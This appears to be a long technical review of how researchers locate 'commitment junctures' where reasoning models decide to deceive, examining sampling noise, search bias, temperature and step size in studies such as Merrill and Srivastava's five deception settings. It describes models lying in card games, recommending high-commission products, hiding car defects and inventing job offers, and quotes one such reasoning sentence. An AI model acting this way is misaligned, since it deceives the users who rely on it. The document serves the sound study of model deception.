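Here $y_k$ is the measurement, $\mu_k$ the true level and $\varepsilon_k$ the measurement noise. The true level changes by a small random amount $\eta_k$ at every step, and by a further $\delta_k$ at a few abrupt changes. The fit adds a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each abrupt change, so the algorithm includes one only if it is large compared with the ordinary small steps, with a squared change in level greater than $\beta$ times their variance.

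This method would suit resampled curves well because drawing fresh continuations at every prefix makes the noise independent, with a known variance of $p(k)(1-p(k))/M$. In the borehole data, the analyst has to estimate the noise from the same readings that contain the changes, and the noise in neighbouring readings may be correlated. In a resampled curve, any variation beyond the sampling noise is real movement, and the analyst only has to determine whether that movement is concentrated or spread out.

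### Commitment junctures in five deception settings

Merrill and Srivastava measure the step between neighbouring sentences directly, without a change-point model. They built five settings in which the model can gain by deceiving, but nobody asks it to. In a card game called Bluff, the model lies if it plays a card that doesn't match the rank it announces. A maze guide earns money for each instruction it gives, and deceives the explorer by recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path. An investment adviser deceives the client by recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest volatility. A used-car seller can conceal a known defect, and a job candidate can invent a higher offer from another company.

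In each case, a program assigns the label from the model's action and the known state of the game, which makes it possible to label tens of millions of continuations. One weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the maze label counts a guide as deceptive even if it only misread the map.

They tested four open-weight models. Three are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and the fourth is GPT-OSS-20B. For each model they collected about 12,500 deceptive and 12,500 honest traces, divided equally among the settings, and estimated each point on a curve from 50 continuations.

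The traces average 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model, and measuring every prefix would have been expensive. For a deceptive trace the procedure therefore starts with a binary search for the earliest prefix at which more than half of the continuations are deceptive. It then takes the gap between measured prefixes with the largest rise, measures a prefix in the middle of that gap, and repeats this eight times. A trace ends up with 14 or 15 measured prefixes, mostly near its steepest rise. (The paper describes the search only for deceptive traces, so it's unclear how it looked for falls in honest ones.)

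A commitment juncture is deceptive if the curve rises there and honest if it falls.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average position in the trace | Honest traces with an honest juncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

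*The Point of No Return* detects no deceptive juncture in most deceptive traces from three of its four models. Averaged over all four, about 65% of deceptive traces have no detected juncture.

The other 65% aren't necessarily drifts, because some of these curves may start too high to rise by 0.3. The breakdown by setting suggests that this happens often. For GPT-OSS-20B as investment adviser, only 2.2% of deceptive traces contain a deceptive juncture, but 78.6% of honest traces contain an honest one. For Qwen-7B as maze guide, the figures are 81.8% and 1.6%. One would expect this pattern if GPT-OSS-20B usually deceives as investment adviser and Qwen-7B rarely does as maze guide.

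The search can also miss jumps. If the probability rises sharply and then falls back between two measured prefixes, neither measurement shows the rise, so nothing triggers further measurements between them. The figures in the table could therefore be too low as well as too high.

### How often does chance produce a juncture?

Merrill and Srivastava justify the threshold of 0.3 by comparing it with sampling noise. An estimate from $M$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. With $M = 50$ it is

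$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

A step is the difference between two such estimates, and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.071^2 + 0.071^2} \approx 0.10$. The threshold is therefore about three standard errors.

For a flat curve at 0.5, we can calculate the chance of a false juncture exactly. With 50 continuations on each side, a measured rise of more than 0.3 means at least 16 more deceptive continuations after the sentence than before it. This is exactly as likely as getting 66 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.0009. (The usual normal approximation for three standard errors gives 0.0013.)

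But a trace contains many boundaries, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one shows a false rise. The table shows this probability for 14 boundaries, roughly the number of prefixes measured per trace, and for 65, the average number of sentences in the Qwen-14B traces. It treats the boundaries as independent, which is close enough here.

| Continuations per prefix | One boundary | 14 boundaries | 65 boundaries |
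|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 56% | 98% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 21% | 66% |
| 50 | 0.09% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.0008% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

With 10 continuations per prefix, nearly every long trace with a flat curve at 0.5 would appear to have a juncture. With 50, the false-positive rate is about 1% when checking 14 boundaries and 6% when checking all of them. A flat curve at 0.5 is close to the worst case, because noise shrinks as the curve approaches 0 or 1. At a true probability of 0.95, a change of 0.3 is about seven standard errors with 50 continuations.

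So noise on flat curves can't account for a juncture rate of 16%, let alone 58%. In the job negotiation, only 2.0% of Qwen-14B's deceptive traces had a deceptive juncture, real or false, so false junctures were rare there. This is limited evidence about other settings, because those curves probably stay near 1, where there is little noise. Noise is even less likely to explain Li and colleagues' critical windows, because a jump of 0.5 with 100 continuations at each cut is at least seven standard errors.

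The 0.3 threshold also separates jumps from a random walk fairly well. A curve that starts at 0.3 and spreads its budget of squared movement, $p_0(1-p_0)$, evenly over fifty sentences moves by about 0.065 per sentence. A step of 0.3 is more than four times that, so a curve that wanders in small steps won't produce one.

Steep drifts are a bigger problem. Suppose the true curve rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over four sentences, in equal steps of 0.2. No true step reaches the threshold of 0.3, but noise can push one past it by adding slightly more than 0.1. The two middle steps each have a 13% chance of counting as a juncture and the two outer steps each have about an 8% chance, so roughly 38% of measurements of this curve would show at least one false juncture. Noise can also hide a real jump, since a true step from 0.3 to 0.7 falls short of the threshold about 16% of the time.

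These errors don't cancel out, because small steps are much more common than large ones. In Merrill and Srivastava's data, roughly two thirds of the measured changes above 0.1 were between 0.1 and 0.2, and few were above 0.3. (Many of the changes between 0.1 and 0.2 may be noise, since they are only one to two standard errors.) Because more steps are just below the threshold than above it, noise will probably push more of them over it than it pulls back. The number of junctures then overestimates the number of true steps above 0.3, even if nearly every juncture corresponds to some real rise. More continuations per prefix would help a lot. With 200, a true step from 0.4 to 0.6 would pass the threshold only about 2% of the time.

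### Searching for the largest rise

The calculations so far assume that nobody chose the boundary because of its measured step, but Merrill and Srivastava do select boundaries this way. Their procedure repeatedly finds the largest measured rise and measures more closely there, which favours places where noise has made the rise look bigger.

To see how much this matters, consider 32 sentences over which the true curve rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, so that each sentence adds 0.0125. The search measures the midpoint. Without noise, each half would account for a rise of 0.2. With noise, the midpoint comes out somewhat too high or too low, so one half seems to rise by more than 0.2 and the other by less, and the search always continues in the half that looks steeper. With 50 continuations, this adds about 0.055 on average to the apparent rise in the chosen half. The next measurement halves the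 remaining rise and adds about 0.055 again:

$$0.40 \to 0.26 \to 0.18 \to 0.15 \to 0.13 \to 0.12$$

After five halvings, the search has narrowed to two neighbouring sentences, and the apparent step between them averages about 0.12. The true step is 0.0125, so the search has inflated it almost tenfold.

An apparent step of 0.12 is still far below the threshold of 0.3, so the search rarely reports a juncture where the probability is only drifting gently. False junctures are more likely where the curve is already steep. If several sentences in a row each raise the probability by 0.2, the search will tend to pick the one whose step is most inflated by noise, and that step may pass the threshold.

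Econometricians face the same problem when they test for a break at an unknown date. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) explains that the economist Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 calculating a test statistic at every possible date and using the largest. Even if there is no break, that maximum is usually larger than the statistic at a date fixed in advance, so it needs its own critical values, which also depend on the range of dates searched. The three standard errors in Merrill and Srivastava's justification don't apply to their boundaries, because those boundaries were not fixed in advance.

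The simplest solution is to discard the search's estimates at the boundary it chose and sample new continuations before and after the sentence. The noise in these new samples didn't influence which boundary was chosen, so it averages zero. In the example with 32 sentences, the new estimate of the step would average 0.0125, the correct value.

This would also take little extra sampling. A trace in the corpus already uses about 730 continuations (14.6 prefixes with 50 each), so 50 new ones on each side of the chosen boundary would add 14%. Using 200 on each side would add about 55% and reduce the standard error of the step from 0.10 to 0.05. The paper's procedure uses the same 50 continuations both to guide the search and to measure the step. One could estimate the inflation by re-measuring a few hundred randomly chosen junctures from the existing corpus and seeing how much their steps shrink.

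In published data of this kind, two consecutive measured prefixes may have ten unmeasured sentences between them. A change of 0.4 in outcome probability across such a gap could be a gradual drift, so it shouldn't count as a juncture until someone has measured the sentences in between.

Human raters also thought that the flagged sentences made the coming lie clearer, which would be surprising if most of the junctures were noise.

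### The sample-size check

Merrill and Srivastava tested whether 50 continuations are enough. They took 100 short deceptive traces that Qwen-7B had produced in the card game and sampled 100 continuations after every sentence to get reference curves. They then recomputed the curves from random subsets of 10, 25 and 50 continuations. When a reference curve had a jump of at least 0.3, the recomputed curve showed it within one sentence of the same place in 74.0% of cases with 10 continuations, 88.2% with 25 and 94.4% with 50.

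These figures are inflated because the subsets come from the same pool as the reference. A subset of 50 makes up half of the reference, so both curves share that half's chance variation. If the reference contains a false jump, the subset will tend to reproduce it, which the check counts as a success.

If one draws $n$ items from a pool of 100 without replacement, the typical difference between the subset and the whole pool is about $\sqrt{1 - n/100}$ times the subset's typical error relative to the true probability. Dividing the difference by this factor gives that error.

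| Continuations | Reported average error | Estimated true average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.109 |
| 25 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.047 |

The errors in the last column shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as sampling theory predicts, while the reported errors shrink faster. At 50 continuations, the real error is about 40% larger than the reported one. A fair comparison requires drawing the 50 continuations separately from the 100 in the reference.

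The check also leaves out the most important kind of error, which is finding a jump in a trace that has none. Its 88.2% recovery rate is how often a smaller sample finds a jump again in traces where the reference has one. By the calculation above, 25 continuations would produce at least one false rise in about two thirds of 65-sentence traces with a flat curve at 0.5. And since the check measured every sentence, it doesn't test the search for the largest rise.

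Bigelow and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that 10 to 20 continuations per alternative token gave nearly the same number of change points as 30. Their smaller samples were also subsets of the 30, so the same criticism applies. Both checks do show that a researcher could save money on a first pass. If 25 continuations per prefix find most of the large jumps, the researcher could use them to locate candidates and spend the savings on fresh continuations at those points.

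### Noise can also hide a drift

Sampling noise makes a curve look more jagged than it is, so it can disguise a gradual rise as well as create a false jump. This matters most for measures based on squared steps. If the true step is $\Delta_k$ and the estimates on both sides are independent, the expected square of the measured step is

$$E\big[\hat\Delta_k^2\big] = \Delta_k^2 + \frac{p(k)(1-p(k))}{M} + \frac{p(k-1)(1-p(k-1))}{M}$$

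Suppose the true probability stays near 0.3 and $M = 50$. The two noise terms then add up to $2 \times 0.21/50 = 0.0084$ per step. Over fifty steps that comes to 0.42, while the expected true movement for a curve that starts at 0.3 is only 0.21. So measured movement would average about 0.63, and two thirds of it would be noise. (If the curve moves close to 0 or 1 along the way, the noise is smaller.)

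The individual steps are just as hard to see. In the version with fifty equal steps, each true step is 0.065, while the standard error of a measured step is 0.092. A perfectly steady rise would therefore look like an irregular zigzag, with many steps going down. Someone who compares only neighbouring sentences could easily conclude that the curve fluctuates at random, or mistake the largest upward step for a turning point.

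The rise is still detectable over a longer span of sentences. Noise adds to the sum of squared steps at every sentence, but it doesn't accumulate in the height of the curve. If a curve climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 over twenty sentences, the difference between its ends has a standard error of about 0.09, so the climb is more than four standard errors. Comparing prefixes that are far apart, or fitting a line through many of them, is therefore a better way to detect a drift.

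Brute force is expensive. Reducing the noise in the example to a tenth of the true movement would take 1,000 continuations per prefix. A cheaper method is to split the 50 continuations at each prefix into two groups of 25, calculate each step once from each group, and multiply the two results instead of squaring one:

$$E\big[\hat\Delta_k^{(1)}\, \hat\Delta_k^{(2)}\big] = \Delta_k^2$$

The noise in the two groups is independent, so it cancels out on average. The products for single steps are still very noisy, and some will be negative, but their average over many traces gives the true amount of squared movement without additional sampling.

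## How does sampling temperature change the shape of the curve?

Taking more continuations reduces sampling noise, but it can't remove the effect of temperature, because temperature changes the true probabilities $p(k)$ that the continuations estimate. The same model can have a curve with a large jump at one temperature and an almost flat curve at another.

### When one token decides

Suppose a single token decides whether a reply is deceptive. At $T = 1$ the model writes the deceptive token with probability 0.6 and the honest one with probability 0.4. Dividing the logits by $T$ raises the ratio of the two probabilities to the power $1/T$:

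$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/T}$$

Before the token, the curve is at $p_T$. At $T = 1$ that is 0.60, so the curve for a deceptive trace jumps by 0.40. At $T = 2$ the curve is at 0.55 before the token and the jump is 0.45. At $T = 0.5$ it is at 0.69 and the jump is 0.31, just above the 0.3 threshold for a commitment juncture. Below a temperature of about 0.48, the same token no longer counts as a commitment juncture. As $T$ approaches 0, the curve before the token approaches 1 and the jump disappears, so the outcome looks settled from the start even though the logits haven't changed.

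The reverse happens in honest traces, where the curve drops from $p_T$ to 0. Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ increases the drop from 0.60 to 0.69 and reduces the share of honest traces from 40% to 31%. A lower temperature therefore makes jumps toward the more likely outcome smaller, and jumps toward the less likely outcome larger but rarer.

Tokens this uncertain are common. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty, while Qwen3-8B solved competition maths problems at $T = 1$. About one token in five had an entropy above 0.672. A 60/40 choice has an entropy of 0.673 in the usual natural-log units, so roughly a fifth of the tokens were at least as uncertain as the one in the example. (Many of them may affect only the wording.)

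In the MMLU physics question, the first digit of the acceleration is a measured token of this kind, with "9" at 54% and "8" at 29%. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the equation in the model's previous sentence works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but the greedy path continued with 9.8. If we take these percentages as the probabilities at $T = 1$ and ignore all other tokens, "9" has a share of 0.65. Its share falls to 0.58 at $T = 2$, rises to 0.78 at $T = 0.5$, and reaches 1 with greedy decoding, so the model then gives the wrong answer every time.

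The other tokens, which together have a 17% chance, hardly matter at low temperature. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "9" is between 0.72 and 0.78 however that 17% is divided. At $T = 2$ it is 0.44 if a single token has the whole 17%, but only 0.25 if seventeen tokens have 1% each. High temperatures therefore also shift probability to text that the model would otherwise rarely write, and that text may lead to a third outcome.

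### When many tokens decide

Now suppose that five tokens matter, each independently leaning towards deception with probability 0.6 at $T = 1$, and that the reply is deceptive if at least three of them go that way. If $q$ is the probability for one token, the curve starts at

$$p(0) = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

| Temperature | One token: curve before it | One token: jump in a deceptive trace | Five tokens: start of the curve |
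|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.09 to the starting probability with one token and 0.14 with five. It also flattens drifts. If the first three of five tokens all go towards deception, the curve rises from 0.68 to 0.82, 0.94 and then 1 at $T = 1$, and from 0.83 to 0.91, 0.97 and then 1 at $T = 0.5$. With 25 tokens and a majority rule, the starting probability is 0.85 at $T = 1$ and about 0.98 at $T = 0.5$.

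An experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4 fits the idea that temperature matters more when more steps have to go right. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), the model had to write out nested expressions so that the originals could be recovered. As the temperature rose from $T = 0$ to $T = 1$, accuracy on expressions nested five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%. On expressions with two levels, it stayed between 53% and 63%.

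Lowering the temperature can make the more likely outcome less likely, because it sharpens the distribution over each next token rather than the distribution over outcomes. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of starting to lie at once and a 60% chance of delaying, after which it again lies with 40% probability and tells the truth with 60%. At $T = 1$ the probability of a lie is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. At $T = 0.5$ it is 0.52, and with greedy decoding it is 0, because the model delays and then tells the truth. In a trace where the model delays and then lies, the probability of a lie jumps by 0.60 when the lie starts at $T = 1$, and by 0.69 at $T = 0.5$.

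Real models also show effects in both directions. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) drew up to 1,024 samples per question at each of several temperatures. Easy questions were solvable at every temperature, but some hard ones were solvable only at particular temperatures. For such a hard question, a curve for "correct answer" could stay at zero at one temperature and rise at another.

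### The greedy limit

At temperature 0 the curve stops being informative. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* for a base trace that the model decoded greedily. Restarting greedy decoding from any prefix picks the same next token as before, and the same is true at each later step, so every continuation reproduces the original ending. If the trace ended in a lie, the curve is 1 everywhere, whether the model strongly favoured the lie throughout or reached it through a token that led by 51% to 49%. The flat curve is therefore not evidence that the model committed early.

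Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the probabilities themselves. For a yes/no question, they calculate how likely the model would be to write each answer at the current point and take the difference of the logarithms:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A $\delta$ of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference for "yes". This percentage can change along a greedy trace because it depends on how far ahead the leading answer is, as well as on which answer leads. But it is closer to a forced-answer curve than to a resampled one, because it is computed without generating the rest of the reasoning.

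Forced answers can still be informative with greedy decoding, because the request for an answer adds text that the original trace didn't contain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used this method on 231 traces of four- and six-digit arithmetic, adding the same final-answer cue at each cut. Greedy decoding removes the jumps from a resampled curve, but it can turn a gradual change into a jump in a forced-answer curve, because a greedy answer is either right or wrong and the curve for a single trace can take only the values 0 and 1. For example, if there are two possible answers and the probability of the right one rises gradually from 0.45 to 0.55, the greedy forced answer switches from wrong to right at a single prefix.

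Greedy decoding can make an error look inevitable even when sampling sometimes avoids it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked an open-weight model a question to which the right answer was to drive and the wrong one to walk, using ten combinations of prompt and thinking mode. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer for all ten. At $T = 0.7$, between 85% and 100% of the 20 samples for each combination ended in the wrong answer. For four of the combinations, 3 of the 20 samples avoided the error.

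A few samples at a higher temperature are only a weak check on this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) ran its main experiments with greedy decoding, then drew three samples at $T = 0.6$ for each of 60 problems in two configurations. All three samples agreed for 75% of the problems in one configuration and 93% in the other, and the paper cites the 93% as support for its view that the model commits to an answer before it finishes reasoning. But even when the answer is still open, with one answer at probability 0.8 and another at 0.2, three samples agree 52% of the time.

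### Top-p and repetition penalties

Top-p sampling can flatten a curve even at $T = 1$, because it removes unlikely tokens. In the physics example, $p = 0.5$ keeps only "9", so the answer looks settled before the model has written the digit. Setting $p = 0.7$ keeps both digits, with "9" at 65% and "8" at 35%. Temperature also affects which tokens top-p removes, because software usually applies temperature first. At $T = 0.5$, "9" has a probability of at least 0.72, so even $p = 0.7$ removes "8".

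Rare tokens matter most when a trace has many points where one could be sampled. Suppose that at each of fifty points the model has a 2% chance of starting a lie. At $T = 1$ the probability that it lies at least once is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. In an honest trace the curve falls gradually from 0.64 to 0 as fewer of these points remain, and in a deceptive one it jumps to 1 where the lie starts. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ keeps only the 98% token at each point, so the model never lies and the curve is flat at 0. Without top-p, the probability of a lie falls to about 17% at $T = 0.7$ and about 2% at $T = 0.5$.

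Small chances of this kind add up in practice. For each GPT-3.5 trace, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the probability of reaching the end without drawing a token that would greatly change the distribution of answers. In most traces this probability was below 20%, even though they left out alternative tokens with less than a 5% chance.

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text, usually by dividing positive logits by a fixed number. Merrill and Srivastava used 1.2. Suppose the car seller's reply will contain either "fault" or "fine", both words have the same logit, and only "fault" has appeared in the reasoning. If both logits are 2, the penalty reduces the chance of "fault" from 50% to 42%. If they are both 20, it reduces it to 3%. The first mention of the fault in the reasoning could therefore move the curve towards concealment just because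 of the penalty.

The penalty also complicates resampling. When a continuation starts, the software has to count the prefix as text the model has already written. If it counts only new tokens, every cut resets the penalty, and the continuations no longer come from the same sampler as the base trace.

### What researchers have tested

Merrill and Srivastava compared 18 decoding settings, combining temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with top-p values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and repetition penalties of 1.1 and 1.2. As in their sample-size check, they used 100 short card-game traces, but they cut each only once, near the middle, and sampled 100 continuations per setting. For each setting, they measured the average length of the continuations and how similar their next sentences were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

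With a repetition penalty of 1.2, raising both temperature and top-p from their lowest to their highest values reduced similarity from 0.75 to 0.44 and increased average length from 381 to 558 tokens. Raising only top-p reduced similarity to 0.53, and raising only temperature reduced it to 0.56. Top-p therefore had at least as much influence as temperature over these ranges, so a study that reports only its temperature omits a setting that can matter just as much.

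Neither measure shows the shape of the curve. The next sentences can differ a lot and still lead to the same lie. A program could label all 180,000 continuations as deceptive or honest, which would show how the deception rate at these midpoints depends on the settings. Finding the curve's shape would require repeating this at many prefixes.

It's also unclear which temperature produced the main results. In the May 2026 version of the paper, the main text gives 0.7, while the appendix gives 0.5 as the setting used throughout. In the five-token example, the curve starts at 0.75 with a temperature of 0.7 and at 0.83 with a temperature of 0.5. If the researchers sampled the base traces at one temperature and the continuations at the other, the curves would also contain the artificial trend from mismatched samplers.

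*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) comes closest to testing whole curves. For 300 school-level maths problems, Zhao sampled five completions after each reasoning step and calculated the entropy of their answers. Zhao classed a curve as monotone if the entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next. The share of monotone curves varied only slightly, between 69.7% and 73.7%, across temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

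This stability doesn't show that the curves kept their shape. A curve that drops to zero in one step and a curve that declines gradually are both monotone, so the share of monotone curves could stay the same even if every jump changed in size. A curve that is zero throughout also counts as monotone, and low temperatures produce more of those. Zhao also generated the base traces at $T = 0.1$, so at all four temperatures the continuations came from a different sampler than the base traces did.

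*The Path of Least Resistance* (2026) varied both prefix length and temperature, and the accuracy of its method for choosing between reasoning paths stayed within about one percentage point. But individual probabilities can change a lot even when overall accuracy stays the same. No published study seems to have recomputed whole outcome-probability curves at several temperatures and compared their jumps.

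Most resampling studies use a single sampling setting. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, used $T = 0.6$ and $p = 0.95$ throughout. They also restricted their analysis to maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so temperature can affect which problems are included as well as the shape of their curves. A problem whose correct answer has a probability of 0.68 at $T = 1$ and 0.83 at $T = 0.5$ would qualify only at the higher temperature.

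### Does a jump belong to the model or to the sampler?

Changing the temperature can make a jump in the curve disappear, but the fork behind it remains. In the physics example, the logits of "9" and "8" at that point are the same at every temperature, and so is the text before it. Even with greedy decoding, a researcher could replace "9" with "8" by hand and see whether the answer changes. The temperature determines how often the model takes each branch, and therefore how high the curve is before the fork and how far it jumps. So the jump is real, but its size depends on both the model and the sampler.

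When the weights give one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, a random number determines which one the model writes. A sentence that the model was certain to write can't move the curve, so every jump in a sampled trace depends partly on a random draw. If a jump marks a decision, the weights and the random sampling produce that decision together.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so the prompt fixes the outcome. The outcome is "settled from the start" only in the sense that another run would give the same result. This doesn't show that the model had already worked out what it would do, because the input fixes the output of any deterministic program, even one that doesn't compute the deciding step until the very end.

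*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that $T = 1$ leaves the learned distribution unmodified, which is an argument for treating it as the model's natural setting. Zhao prefers 0.7 and argues that lower temperatures understate the model's uncertainty, while higher ones add noise unrelated to it. That argument assumes that the model has one true level of uncertainty and that sampling at 0.7 reveals it, which is hard to justify when the probabilities change continuously with $T$.

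The relevant settings for estimating when a deployed model is likely to lie are the ones used in deployment. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly because lower ones can trap a model in repetitive loops. Even within that range, the five-token curve can start anywhere from 0.68 to 0.78.

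Using the same temperature for two models doesn't make their curves comparable either. If all of one model's logits are twice as large as another's, its curves at $T = 1$ are identical to the other's at $T = 0.5$. Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B differ in how many of their deceptive traces contain a deceptive juncture, and some of that gap could come from a difference in how sharp their token probabilities are. One could test this by sampling new base traces and continuations from both models at several temperatures. If the gap mostly disappeared at some pair of temperatures, sharpness would plausibly explain it.

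## How do the size of the step and the definition of the outcome change the shape?

Even with the model and decoding settings fixed, how sharp a curve looks depends on how much text the researcher leaves between neighbouring cuts and which finished traces they count as deceptive.

### The same process on two grids

Suppose each clause of the reasoning raises the log-odds of deception, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by exactly 1, from −4 to 4. The last two columns show what a researcher would measure by cutting the reasoning after every clause and after every second clause, respectively.

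| Log-odds | Probability | Rise, cutting after every clause | Rise, cutting after every second clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | | |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

With a cut after every clause, the largest rise is 0.23, so the trace has no commitment juncture by the 0.3 rule. With a cut after every second clause, the trace has two junctures, each a rise of 0.38. If this second set of cuts starts one clause later, the trace has one juncture, a rise of 0.46, from 0.27 to 0.73.

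A curve is therefore sharp or gradual only relative to a unit of text. Larger units make larger steps because the expected sum of the squared steps, $p_0(1-p_0)$, is the same for any unit, and larger units divide it among fewer steps. For $p_0 = 0.3$ and a trace of 50 sentences, the typical (root-mean-square) step is 0.065 per sentence. If the sentences form five paragraphs, it is 0.20 per paragraph. At 29 tokens per sentence, the average in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, it is 0.012 per token.

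If the step is the whole trace, every deceptive trace that starts below 0.7 has a jump. A curve with one point per agent turn (everything a model writes between two replies from its environment) is almost as coarse when the agent plans and carries out a lie within one turn. The smallest natural step is a single token.

Sentence length also varies between models. In Merrill and Srivastava's corpus, GPT-OSS-20B averages 9.2 words per sentence and Qwen-7B 14.5. A rise of $h$ in log-odds raises the probability by at most $\tanh(h/4)$. If both models' log-odds rose by 0.1 per word, an average sentence could raise the probability by at most 0.23 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.35 for Qwen-7B, so only Qwen-7B's could pass the threshold.

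Sentence length could explain part of the gap between the two models, but probably not most of it. Qwen-7B's sentences have nearly the same average length in all five settings, 14.0 to 14.9 words, while the share of its deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture ranges from 42.2% to 81.8%. GPT-OSS-20B writes the shortest sentences but has the most downward junctures in honest traces. Llama-8B's results fit this explanation better. Its sentences are longest in the car sales setting, averaging 18.2 words, and 78.3% of its deceptive traces there have a juncture, compared with at most 50.4% in the other settings.

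### Probability or log-odds?

The example plots as a straight line in log-odds and as an S-shape in probability. The first two clauses together add 0.10 to the probability, the middle two add 0.46, and the last two add 0.10. A reader who saw only the probabilities might conclude that something special happened in the middle.

With a fixed threshold for the change in probability, how much a sentence must change the odds also depends on where the curve stands. A sentence has to multiply the odds of deception by about 3.4 to raise the probability from 0.35 to 0.65, by 6 to raise it from 0.60 to 0.90, and by 44 to raise it from 0.01 to 0.31. By Bayes' rule, a factor of 6 means that the sentence is six times as common in deceptive continuations as in honest ones.

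Probability is the right scale for questions about how often something happens, such as how many lies to expect or whether a monitor should interrupt the model. The martingale results also hold for probabilities but not for log-odds. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly different sentences favour deception, and for rare outcomes. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 makes a lie ten times as likely but is almost invisible on a probability plot.

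However, log-odds are hard to estimate when the probability is near 0 or 1. With 50 continuations, their standard error is about 0.28 at a probability of 0.5 and about 1 at 0.02. If the outcome occurs in none of the 50, the estimated log-odds are not finite.

Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the effect of selecting deceptive traces either. Among traces that end in deception, the expected change in log-odds at the next sentence is

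$$\sum_s P(s \mid \text{deceptive}) \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{deceptive})}{P(s \mid \text{honest})}$$

where both probabilities are for the same prefix. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative. So the average log-odds rise in such traces whatever the outcome is, including a reply with an even number of letters.

### What wide spacing hides

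Wide spacing can also make a jump look like a gradual shift if the researcher joins the measured points with straight lines. A jump of 0.6 somewhere between two cuts 16 tokens apart then looks like a steady rise of about 0.04 per token.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much this matters. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token of a greedy base trace, with 200 continuations for each likely next token. They then tested how well cheaper curves reproduced the result. Their measure of error was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each answer. Near abrupt changes, with 30 continuations, the error was 0.067 with cuts every 4 tokens, 0.094 with cuts every 8 and 0.159 with cuts every 16. Wider spacing hardly increased it further, because by then the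 curve had missed the change altogether. (An autonomous AI agent carried out this research and drafted the paper under human direction.)

Rises and falls in the probability can also cancel out between two cuts. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 continuations after every token in maths solutions from seven models. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the probability of a correct answer fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. A researcher who cut only before the first drop and after the recovery would see only a rise of 0.11.

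Merrill and Srivastava's search can miss such movements, and so can Pivotal Token Search, from the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Pivotal Token Search splits a text into segments and keeps splitting each one until the change across it is below a threshold or the segment is a single token. This finds every important token if the curve moves almost entirely in one direction. But with a threshold of 0.2, which Ko and colleagues give as the report's value, the search would stop at a segment where the probability starts at 0.69 and ends at 0.80, and miss both drops.

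### Does a sentence's jump come from one token?

A jump at a sentence boundary could come from a single word or from the whole sentence. The fifth sentence of Trace A, "Best to tell her the car has never had mechanical trouble", raised the probability of deception from 0.20 to 0.85. Within that sentence, the probability might rise to 0.25 after "Best to tell her", to 0.35 after "the car has" and to 0.85 after "never", so most of the jump would come from one word. A sentence that built up to the same lie through several qualifications could raise the probability by the same amount in several small steps.

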